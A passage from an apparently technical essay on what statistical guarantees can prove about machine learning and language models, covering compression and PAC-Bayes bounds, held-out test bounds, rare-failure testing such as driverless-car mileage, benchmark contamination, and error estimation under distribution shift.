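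If that pattern continues, the information per token declines, and so does every term that depends on c. But for the models tested, this approach gave worse bounds than rounding the weights. The curves for the two approaches cross between 20 and 30 billion parameters, beyond the largest Pythia model. One step in the argument also relies on an estimate where a strict proof would need a lower limit. The case that larger models have smaller gaps is therefore plausible and partly measured, but it depends on a scaling pattern that nobody has derived. The bound has the same restriction to contexts already seen, and it covers a rounded and smoothed copy of the model.

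### Bounds for the unmodified model

Two works from 2026 try to bound the error of the original model without compressing it. One of them shows that a bound can be called "non-vacuous" and still guarantee little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers inside one layer as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of thousands. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal replaced the layer's numbers with this reconstruction, counted the features in use, and derived a penalty from the number of ways to choose that many features. They then added the average difference in loss between the original model and the model with the reconstructed layer.

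For GPT-2, the guaranteed loss was 14.84 bits per token and the measured loss was 7.37. Random guessing would give a loss of 15.62 bits, so the bound guarantees that the right token gets, on average, about 1.7 times the probability it would get from random guessing. For Google's Gemma-2B, the guaranteed loss was 13.60 bits, the measured loss was 6.43, and the loss from random guessing was 17.97. When GPT-2's set of features was estimated from about a thousand short sequences, the bound became vacuous.

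The features were not very sparse either. GPT-2's set contained 24,399 of the 24,576 in the dictionary. The published bound is looser than necessary because it uses an approximation that greatly overestimates the number of possible sets of this size. Choosing 24,399 features is the same as choosing 177 to leave out, which can be done in far fewer ways. With the exact count, the bound for GPT-2 falls to about 9.3 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a still tighter bound. They prefer their own because it links the guarantee to the model's internal structure. That link makes their bound worth studying but doesn't justify relying on it.

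Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, have a more practical method. Take a large classifier f that has no useful bound, and a simpler stand-in h that does. Whenever f gives a wrong answer, either h is wrong too or the two disagree. It follows that

R(f) ≤ R(h) + the chance that f and h disagree

Measuring disagreement requires only inputs without correct answers, drawn from the same source and not used in either training run. Exact binomial probabilities then give an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, based on the measured rate. The method does not require changes to the design or training of f.

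They computed error bounds for an ordinary image network whose test error on CIFAR-10 photographs was 5.84%. A compressed stand-in had a guaranteed error of at most 20.15%, and accounting for its disagreement with the original network raised the original's bound to 35.06%. A PAC-Bayes stand-in gave a bound of 28.13%. A norm-based bound on the same network was about 4 × 10²¹ percent. The best bound, 17.36%, used no compression argument. They trained its stand-in on a random part of the data and got the stand-in's guarantee by testing it on the rest.

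They also certified two language models that label Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT, the smaller model, had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152, close to the maximum, because the stand-in that compressed well enough did not imitate GPT-2 closely.

The same inequality can bound the difference between the true error rates of a model and its compressed copy. When Bazinet and colleagues rounded the two review classifiers to 4 bits per weight, the bound on this difference was about 2 percentage points. The rounded models were still too large to have useful bounds of their own. Bazinet and colleagues think the method might extend to models that generate text, but so far it covers only classification.

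### Describing only the change

A developer who adapts an existing model needs to describe only the adaptation if the existing model is fixed in advance, because the decompression program can then include that model. The shortest adaptation is a prompt. Madras and colleagues bounded the error of Gemini 2.0 Flash at detecting hate speech, using a language model's probability for each prompt as the weight P(f). With the prompt "Is this hate speech?" and 160 labelled comments, the bound was about 47% at 90% confidence, and the test error was 11%. A longer prompt, chosen only for its accuracy, had a vacuous bound because long and unusual wording has a low probability.

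*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) applied this idea to a common way of improving models at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model attempts many problems, a program checks each answer, and training makes the choices that led to right answers more likely. These models choose their tokens at random, so they can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. This randomness depends on the model and adds to the randomness from drawing the questions.

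They separated the two with a mathematical device called the Gumbel-max trick. Before the model answers, draw a random number for every possible token at every position. At each step, add these numbers to the model's scores and pick the token with the highest total. The answers have exactly the same probabilities as before, but each is now a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the adaptation. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to both kinds of luck. For answers scored right or wrong, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

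true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training questions, k is the number of answers sampled for each, and C is the size of the adaptation in bits. The true accuracy is an average over new questions from the same source, so this bound is not restricted to contexts already seen, as the token-level bound is.

To make C small, Zhu and colleagues first trained a large adaptation, the "teacher", on top of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They then trained a tiny "student" adaptation to imitate the teacher's token probabilities on answers the student had written. The student has 3,984 adjustable numbers, 16 at each of 249 places in the network. After rounding each number to one of five levels and coding the result, they could describe the student in 3,426 to 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte. The theorem has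 no penalty for the teacher's size, because the teacher is used only to find the student. Training the tiny adaptation directly, without a teacher, lowered the bounds by 15% on average.

They tested four domains: mathematics, programming, general knowledge, and translating questions into SQL, the standard database query language. At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the unadapted model's. The gap to the student's measured accuracy varies with the penalty in the formula. In mathematics, with about 456,000 questions, the total penalty is about 11 points: 7.7 for describing the adaptation, 1.0 for the randomness of the answers, and 2.2 for scoring a sample of 4,096 questions instead of the whole set. The SQL adaptation is about the same size, but with 2.5 million questions its penalty is only 6 points.

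These are the most useful bounds in this line of work, because they concern whether whole answers are right and are close to the measured results. However, the students with these bounds retained only 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also point out that many deployed models have far more than 4 billion parameters, and that nobody has shown that such small adaptations would work as well in those models.

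The theorem also assumes that the existing model was fixed independently of the training questions. Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, and the mathematics questions came from collections published in 2024 and 2025, so the model's training data may have included some of them with their answers. If so, its measured accuracy on those questions could be higher than on new ones, and the penalty for the small adaptation would not account for the difference. A developer could avoid this problem by using questions written after the model's training ended. The LLaMA2 bounds do not have this problem, because their penalty covers the description of the whole model.

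### When the questions come from somewhere else

Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds apply only when the questions in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training. This condition is hard to meet even if nothing changes after deployment. Their SQL questions are synthetic, so the guarantee covers only more questions from the same generator, and a company's staff might ask for data quite differently. The bound for their general-knowledge set applies to a mixture of medical, legal and science questions, so a law firm would learn little from it about legal questions alone. They also exclude live online tools and environments that change between training and deployment, which rules out many uses of software agents.

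None of the other methods gives a guarantee for text from a new source either. The document-level bounds don't cover documents from a new source, and a stand-in that agrees with the original model on old inputs may disagree with it on new ones. The token-level bounds don't cover even new contexts from the old source. A shorter description of the model doesn't help, because it limits only how much the model could have adjusted to its sample, not how much the next source differs.

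Zhu and colleagues extend their theorem to a new source, if the developer has a random sample of questions from it and a program that can check the answers. If nobody used those questions to choose the model, the description penalty disappears. With 4,096 new questions and 64 answers to each, the remaining margin is about 2.4 points, however large the model is. They tested each of the four students on the other three domains, and in nine of the twelve combinations the guaranteed accuracy was above the unadapted model's accuracy. The student trained on mathematics did best, with a guarantee on general knowledge 25.9 points above the unadapted model's accuracy. No student from another domain had a guaranteed accuracy above 13% on SQL. Nobody could have predicted from the original bounds which combinations would work, and the extension gives a guarantee only after someone has identified the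 new source and collected questions from it.

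## What can a held-out test prove?

Developers can get a much tighter bound by holding back some labelled cases and testing the finished model on them. They don't need to describe the model in few bits to do this. The spam filter's 3.2% came from such a test. The margin depends on the number of test cases and the confidence level, and it is the same for a filter with 20 settings and a transformer with 70 billion parameters.

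### Why the size of the model drops out

The finite-class penalty ln|H| disappears if developers finalize the model before anyone draws the test cases, because there is only one candidate and ln 1 is zero. Each test case is then like tossing a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability equal to the model's true error rate.

Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.05 + √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 8.9%. The statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a tighter method in 1934. For each possible error rate p, calculate the chance of seeing 50 errors or fewer:

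Σ (1000 choose j) pʲ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0 to 50

The bound is the largest p for which this chance is at least 5%, about 6.3%. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it is the same for every error rate, including rates near 50%, where chance affects the test result most. A model with a true error rate of 8.9% would have less than one chance in 50,000 of making so few errors. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful when answers can get partial credit, which the exact binomial bound doesn't cover.

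| Errors in the test | Hoeffding bound (95%) | Exact binomial bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 in 10,000 | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 0 in 1,000 | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| 3 in 30 | 32.3% | 23.9% |

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends the exact bound over the common practice of reporting the error rate plus or minus two standard deviations. That practice is misleading when errors are rare. A model that makes no errors on the test gets an interval of zero width, even if the test had only ten examples.

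### What the training-data bounds are for

Bazinet and colleagues computed a best bound of 17.36%, at 99% confidence, for an image network with a test error of 5.84%. If that test error came from one test on 10,000 fresh images, the exact bound at the same confidence would be about 6.4%. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) likewise reports that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from held-out data.

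One reason to use a bound computed from training data instead is that labelled cases can be scarce. Langford points out that examples held back for testing can't improve the model, and that for some learning problems the loss is severe. But scarcity alone doesn't make a training-data bound tighter. In a small artificial classification task, *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) found that PAC-Bayes bounds could be competitive with a looser approximation to the test-set bound but were not as tight as the exact binomial version. Bazinet and colleagues argue instead that the extra inputs their method needs are cheap because nobody has to label them.

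A held-out test can show that a network does well on new cases without showing why, and people who work on compression bounds mainly want that explanation. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) guaranteed an error of at most 58.2% on CIFAR-10 when their bound covered all of training. The figure fell to 16.6% when they first trained a network on part of the data and then bounded only the later adjustment. But that adjustment had almost no effect, and the improved bound was close to an ordinary Hoeffding bound on held-out data, so it didn't explain the success of the first stage. Lotfi and colleagues prefer the 58.2% bound for that reason. Their later work on language models had the same aim.

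*Position* (2025), a critique of generalization measures for deep learning, questions whether the compression bounds explain much either. As the training set grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while its measured complexity hardly changed. Uncompressed networks often have almost no training error, so the bound may describe the compression scheme better than it describes the original network. This dispute matters to theorists, but an engineer with enough fresh labelled cases should use the test-set bound.

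### Rare failures

When a test produces no failures, the exact bound has a simple form. A system that fails with probability p on each trial gets through n independent trials without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of approximately ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, but many trials are still needed when the tolerable failure rate is very low.

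Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one answer in a million. It needs about three million answers, drawn at random from real use, none of them dangerous. If a doctor spends a minute on each, checking them all takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Even if the test succeeds, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day could still give about one dangerous answer daily.

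*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, though the rule-makers had excluded software faults from it. The requirement is not excessive, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Demonstrating that rate by testing, at 95% confidence, would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

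In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA analyzed a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would fail about once in ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for one failure, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate well.

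Finding and fixing bugs doesn't make the method work. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six experimental programs and estimated that finding just the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures are found early, leaving those that rarely cause one. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a long run without failure before the repair is weak evidence that the repaired program is reliable.

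Systems that run rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, software that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, needs only 16 days of testing for the same target. Many learned models can process test cases far faster than they will receive them in use, so the bottleneck is usually finding representative cases and deciding whether the answers are right.

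### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has the same rate, its chance of completing a mile without a fatality is R = 1 − 0.0000000109. The number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million

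A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles that the test requires if nobody dies. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so most cars that safe would fail the shorter test.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below the human one, would require the cars to drive until about 96 people had died. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injury rates are more practical to test because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Only about four million miles without an injury would be needed to show that the injury rate is below the human one.

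Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 275 million miles by mid-2026, but in commercial service, after release. Kalra and Paddock's calculation also treats every mile as an independent trial with the same risk, although driving a mile past a school is a different test from driving a mile on an empty freeway.

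### How the bound goes wrong

Langford describes the test-set bound as a game between a learner and a verifier. The learner must commit to a model without knowing the test examples, and the verifier must draw those examples independently from the source. Language-model benchmarks often violate one of these conditions.

**Reusing the test.** If developers fix 100 versions in advance, test them all on the same 1,000 cases and keep the best, the union bound raises the Hoeffding margin from 3.9 points to a still tolerable 6.2. The test score can be much more misleading if they use each result to design the next version. For example, someone could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, reverse every set that scores below half, and then take the majority answer to each question. Those majority answers will score about 79% on that test and 50% on any other.

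Real developers don't behave like this, and the evidence on ordinary reuse is reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but models that scored higher on the old tests also did better on the new ones. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse. Whichever the cause, a bound computed from the old test would not have held on the new one.

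**Leaked questions.** Developers train language models on web text, which can include published benchmarks and their answers. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 300 of 1,000 test questions and makes 50 errors on the other 700. The naive bound, based on all 1,000 questions, is still 6.3%. But the model's error rate on new questions is about 7.1%, and the correct bound, based on the 700 it hadn't memorized, is about 9.0%.

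Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned new problems in the style of a popular public set to test whether leaks had inflated scores on it. Several families of models did worse on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that gave the text of the old problems a higher probability, which suggests partial memorization. Many of the strongest models showed little or no drop, so a leak doesn't always inflate the score by much, but a developer who wants a guarantee can't assume that the score isn't inflated. Questions written after training has ended avoid the problem, and keeping them private protects the test for later models.

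**Clustered questions.** A reading test may ask ten questions about each of 100 passages. In the extreme case where a model gets all ten right or all ten wrong on every passage, the test contains 100 independent trials rather than 1,000. Fifty errors then count as five failures in 100, and the exact upper bound on the error rate rises from 6.3% to 10.2%. Evan Miller of Anthropic, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), found that accounting for such clusters could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as discarding eight-ninths of the questions.

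A test measures how often the model disagrees with the answer key, which may itself contain errors. If the model is wrong, either it disagrees with the key or the key is wrong too, so its true error rate is at most the disagreement rate plus the key's own error rate. Aryo Gema and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contained an error. A key that was wrong that often would raise a 6.3% upper bound on the model's error rate to 12.8%. It could also make a model that answered every question correctly appear to fail about one in fifteen.

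**Small benchmarks.** Some prominent mathematics tests have only 30 questions. A model that gets 27 right has a guaranteed accuracy of 76%, and even a perfect score guarantees only about 90%. Running each question many times doesn't remove this limit, because the repeats measure only how consistently the model answers the same 30 questions.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that a test result describes the exact configuration tested. If the developer changes the prompt, the model or a tool the model can call, the result may no longer apply. They also warn against inferring a failure rate from a list of incidents. Ten reported failures could come from a thousand tasks or a billion, and few operators publish the number of tasks.

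An operator can avoid all of these mistakes and still test a system under conditions that differ from those it will be used in. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others, because the users did different things with it. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

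## What survives of a guarantee when the data change?

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves that, for models that answer yes or no, the error rate in a new setting is at most the error rate in the old one, plus a distance between the two sets of inputs, plus the combined error of the single model that does best across both settings. Developers can estimate the first two terms without labelling any new cases, but not the third.

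### A bound with one term that nobody can measure

Let p be the old source, q the new one, and H the class of models that training could produce. For every model f in H,

R_q(f) ≤ R_p(f) + D + λ

A test on held-out cases gives a limit on R_p(f). D is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. λ is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single model in H achieves.

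The proof compares f with g, the model that achieves λ. If f is wrong about a new case, then either g is wrong too or the two disagree. Bazinet and colleagues used their stand-in model in the same way. So R_q(f) is at most R_q(g) plus the rate at which f and g disagree on new inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on old inputs by at most D. On old cases they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R_p(f) + R_p(g). R_q(f) is therefore at most R_p(f) + D + R_p(g) + R_q(g), where the last two terms sum to λ.

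Computing λ requires labels for new cases, because it depends on error rates on those cases. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in many applications, such as spam filtering, where people mostly agree about what counts as spam. But they describe their bound as relative to λ rather than absolute.

The distance D can be so large that the bound is vacuous. If old inputs look even slightly different from new ones, a flexible enough class of models will contain two that agree on every old input and disagree on every new one, which makes D equal to 1. Estimating D from samples also adds a penalty that grows with the VC dimension. For a transformer that can memorize a million arbitrary labels, and a million unlabelled inputs from each source, this penalty alone is over 20. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*,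 describe such bounds as typically vacuous in practice.

Labelled cases from the new source reduce both problems. If developers give the new cases weight α in training and the old ones 1 − α, the contribution of D and λ is proportional to 1 − α.

### The inputs stay the same and the error nearly triples

Suppose a spam filter errs on 5% of an office's mail. A tenth of the mail consists of suppliers' newsletters, which the staff have always treated as spam. The staff then decide that they want to read them. The messages themselves do not change, but the right answer flips for a tenth of them. If the filter was as accurate on newsletters as on other mail, it is now wrong about the 95% of newsletters it used to classify correctly and right about the other 5%. Its error rate becomes

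0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%

D is zero here because the inputs have the same distribution as before. Every filter is wrong about each newsletter either before the change or after it, so λ is at least 10% and the bound is at least 15%. The theorem therefore holds. But anyone who assumed λ was negligible would have promised a bound of 5%, and an alarm triggered by changes in incoming mail would not have gone off.

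Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this difficulty is general. Suppose someone knows the old source completely, including its labels, and the exact distribution of the new inputs. They can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if their assumptions leave a single possibility for q(y|x), the relationship between inputs and right answers. Anyone who knew that relationship could also construct the best possible classifier, so measuring a model's accuracy without labels is, in general, as hard as finding the right answers.

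In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Shai Ben-David, Tyler Lu and colleagues (2010) considered learners that use labelled old data and unlabelled new data to train a model for the new source. Even under covariate shift, such a learner can fail unless the two sets of inputs are close and some single model does well on both. These two conditions correspond to D and λ in the bound.

A small example shows how much the assumption matters. A crude filter blocks every message that contains a link. A fifth of the mail is spam, and links appear in 90% of spam and 10% of genuine mail, so the filter errs on 10% of messages. One month the share of messages with links rises from 26% to 50%. The unlabelled mail is consistent with all of these explanations:

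| What changed | Share of mail that is spam | Filter's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers sent more, and each kind of mail looks as it did (label shift) | 50% | 10% |
| More messages contain links, but a message with a link is as likely to be spam as before (covariate shift) | 36% | 17% |
| Staff began sharing links with each other (neither) | 20% | 34% |

Garg and colleagues prove the same point more generally for the first two rows. Any method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, because it receives identical data in both cases.

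### Reweighting the old cases

An operator who is willing to assume one type of shift can reuse the old test. Under covariate shift, the new risk is an average over old cases in which each case counts according to how much more common its input has become:

R_q(f) = E_p[ (q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) ]

In the earlier bank example, the model's error rate rose to 12.5% when the mix of salaried and self-employed applicants changed from 90:10 to 50:50. Reweighting the old test results gives the same figure. Each salaried case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each self-employed case gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

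Reweighting makes the estimate less certain because a few cases now count for a lot. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where the w are the weights, measures this loss. If the old test had 1,000 cases, 100 of them self-employed, and half of applicants are now self-employed, the effective size is 360, and Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence widens from 3.9 to 6.5 percentage points. If 90% were self-employed, the effective size would be 123. An applicant type absent from the old test has no finite weight, and the test can't show how the model treats it.

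Under label shift, the weights are q(y)/p(y). The operator does not see the new outcomes but can sometimes work out how common each one is. In the link example, if s is the new share of spam, then 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) must equal 50%, so s is 50%. The same kinds of weights can adapt conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers for each input.

A bank with two types of applicant can find q(x)/p(x) by counting. For photographs or text, it has to estimate the ratio, usually by training a second model to tell old inputs from new ones, and the margin above does not allow for errors in that estimate. The assumed type of shift may also account for only part of the change. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied retinal scans whose official training and test sets contain the diagnoses in different proportions.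 Models gave many wrong answers that did not change when the image was slightly altered, so their average consistency was far above their accuracy. Correcting for the changed proportions recovered about 40% of that gap.

### Bounding the worst source within a distance

In distributionally robust optimization, the developer chooses a distance ρ and bounds the highest risk over every source within ρ of the old one, so the developer doesn't have to guess the new source.

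One possible measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any event. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the risk cannot rise by more than this distance. A bound for every source within 0.1 therefore adds 10 points, which takes the office filter from 5% to 15%. The new bound covers the newsletters, because the right answer changed for only a tenth of the mail. The increase is so large because the bound also covers any other change to a tenth of the cases, however harmful.

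Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that inputs would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. If L is the most that the loss can change when an input moves by one unit, then

R_q(f) ≤ R_p(f) + ρL

If L is 0.5 and the inputs move by 0.1 on average, the risk rises by at most 5 points. This penalty can be much smaller, but it depends on more assumptions. The loss has to change gradually. A right-or-wrong loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the model's decision boundary, so developers must substitute a smoother one. They also need a proven limit on how sharply the network's output can change, and this limit can be far above the true value. Finally, the bound assumes covariate shift, so it doesn't cover the change of mind about newsletters.

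The guarantee then depends on ρ, which Gokavarapu and colleagues say is "either chosen by design or estimated". Estimating it takes a sample of the new inputs, and the size of the sample depends on how many numbers describe each input. A developer who chooses ρ can get a more attractive bound by choosing a smaller value. A regulator or customer could set it instead, perhaps by measuring the largest change in past records, as a bank might do with the last recession, but the next change could be larger. The guarantee also depends on which kinds of change the set includes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a robustness guarantee may assume a kind of change unlike natural distribution shift.

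### Estimating the error from unlabelled cases

Operators often have plenty of new inputs but no labels for them. Several methods use those inputs to estimate the new error rate. The estimates have often been good in tests on real shifts, but they are not guarantees.

Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced, uses a model's own confidence to estimate its error rate on new data. Suppose a model errs on 10% of labelled old cases. The method finds the confidence level below which 10% of those cases fall, say 0.7, and then counts how many new cases fall below the same level. If 18% do, the estimated error rate is 18%. Garg and colleagues tested this mainly on image classifiers, using artificially corrupted pictures, newly collected test sets, satellite photographs and other changed data. On most benchmarks, the estimated accuracy differed from the true accuracy by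 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average.

The estimates were much worse when familiar categories contained unfamiliar members, as when a model learns "bear" from some species and is tested on others. The average difference in these tests was between 7 and 18 points. The method assumes that a given level of confidence means the same thing in the new setting, but a model can be confident and wrong about a species absent from its training data.

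Another possible signal is whether a prediction stays the same when the image is slightly rotated, blurred or changed in brightness. Kalita and Singh found that on unaltered images this signal detected errors less well than plain confidence, and for one group of networks it took 8 to 15 times the computation. It helped on noisy images, but not on kinds of shift that they had not used to fit the method.

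In a different approach, which compares many models, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 for *Accuracy on the Line* and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data. After they rescaled the axes to stretch the ends of the range, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. Such a line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on a re-collected version of ImageNet, and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite photographs from later years. In many of these comparisons, older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line as neural networks.

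For slides of breast tissue, a model's test accuracy at the hospitals that supplied its training data did not predict its accuracy at a new hospital. Laboratories stain and photograph tissue differently, and models that were 95% accurate on slides from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new one.

Fitting such a line requires labels from the new source. For neural networks, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, instead measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, which needs no labels. Where the networks' accuracies on old and new inputs were linearly related, their rates of agreement were too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An operator can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict a model's new accuracy from its old accuracy. For one re-collected set of small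 photographs, the agreement line predicts that a model with 95% accuracy on the old test will score 88.6% on the new one, and the line fitted to true accuracies predicts 87.9%.

These predictions had an average error of 0.3 to 2.1 points on seven of the eight shifts where the linear relationship held, and 3.9 points on the eighth. On the hospital slides and on wildlife photographs from new cameras, where agreement was scattered, the error was about 5 points, compared with about 12 for thresholded confidence. Operators can see the scatter without labels, which gives them some warning that the prediction may be poor.

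That check depends on an observed regularity, and it would fail for the newsletters. In that example, the old and new inputs have the same distribution, so every pair of filters would agree equally often on both. The points would fall exactly on a line, and the method would predict an unchanged error rate of 5%. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither kind of line appears under every shift.

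The paired models must also differ enough. Developers now often start from one large pretrained model and adjust it lightly, which tends to produce near-copies. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of varying the copies: changing the order of the training data, the subset of data used, or the random starting values of the final layer. Only changing the starting values reliably produced the agreement line.

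### A bound that depends on a critic

Most of these methods aim to be close on average, so they often predict too few errors. Rosenfeld and Garg wanted a figure that the true error rate would rarely exceed. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, and under an assumption described below,

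R_q(f) ≤ old test error + (disagreement on new inputs − disagreement on old inputs) + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / 2nm)

Here n is the number of old cases and m the number of new inputs. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of old cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 15% of new ones. With 5,000 of each and 99% confidence, the sampling term is 4.8 points and the bound is about 23%. This bound compares the deployed model with only one critic, whereas Ben-David and colleagues' distance allows for any two models in the class. The critic is also a linear model that uses the deployed network's features or final scores, which makes the bound less likely to be vacuous.

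The assumption is that the true answers do not differ from the model's answers by more than the critic's do, when each difference is measured as the increase from old inputs to new. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because nobody chooses the true answers in order to defeat the model. They compared the bound with other methods on 11 image benchmarks:

| Method | Shifts where the true error did not exceed the estimate | Average distance from the true error |
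|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12% | 10.6 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30% | 6.7 points |
| Critic using the model's final scores | 98.9% | 15.0 points |
| Critic using all of the model's last-layer features | 100% | 28.1 points |

The method's higher success rate comes with estimates that are often much too pessimistic. The method is also known to be less reliable when developers train a network so that its features do not reveal whether an input came from the old source or the new one. The critic then has little information to use, and the final-score version of the bound held for only 75% of shifts.

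Rosenfeld and Garg call their bound "almost" provable because it rests on an assumption that is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. Confirming the assumption for a particular shift therefore requires the labels that the method was meant to do without. The assumption is false for the newsletters. If the new inputs are like the old ones, the critic cannot disagree with the model more on the new inputs than on the old. With the same sample sizes, the bound would therefore be about 10%, while the true error rate would be 14%.

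The 98.9% describes a collection of benchmarks. It would give the chance that the bound holds for the next shift only if that shift were exchangeable with the ones in the collection. Rosenfeld and Garg showed the difficulty by adjusting the older methods to reach a chosen success rate on all the datasets except one, then applying them to the one left out. The methods came fairly close to the chosen rate but did not reach it.

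### What the newest tool promises

Accuracy can be the wrong quantity to estimate. If 1% of skin lesions are cancers, a model that labels every lesion harmless is 99% accurate but misses every cancer. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that adjusts the model's confidence separately for each category, so that overconfidence about common conditions does not hide errors on rare ones, and then combines several confidence scores. The paper tests MOVAL in 6,572 settings, mostly with medical images, including skin photographs from other institutions and brain scans from other machines.

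For classification, MOVAL's estimates of accuracy were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. Its estimates of the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right, were off by an average of 14.8 points, down from 20.6. Its estimates of the share of true cases found were off by an average of 15.8 points, which is too much for a clinic that needs to know whether a model finds 95% or 80% of cancers. MOVAL was better at estimating how well models outline organs and lesions in scans, with average errors in the F1 score of 3.4 points for flat images and 7.7 for three-dimensional ones.

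Li and colleagues intend the tool mainly for changes in how a hospital acquires its images. They advise users to check that the definition of each diagnosis has not changed and that the patients come from a similar population. They expect the best results when each diagnosis is about as common as before. They write that "no distribution-free guarantee should be expected under arbitrary shift", and for severe shifts they recommend labelling a small sample of new cases.

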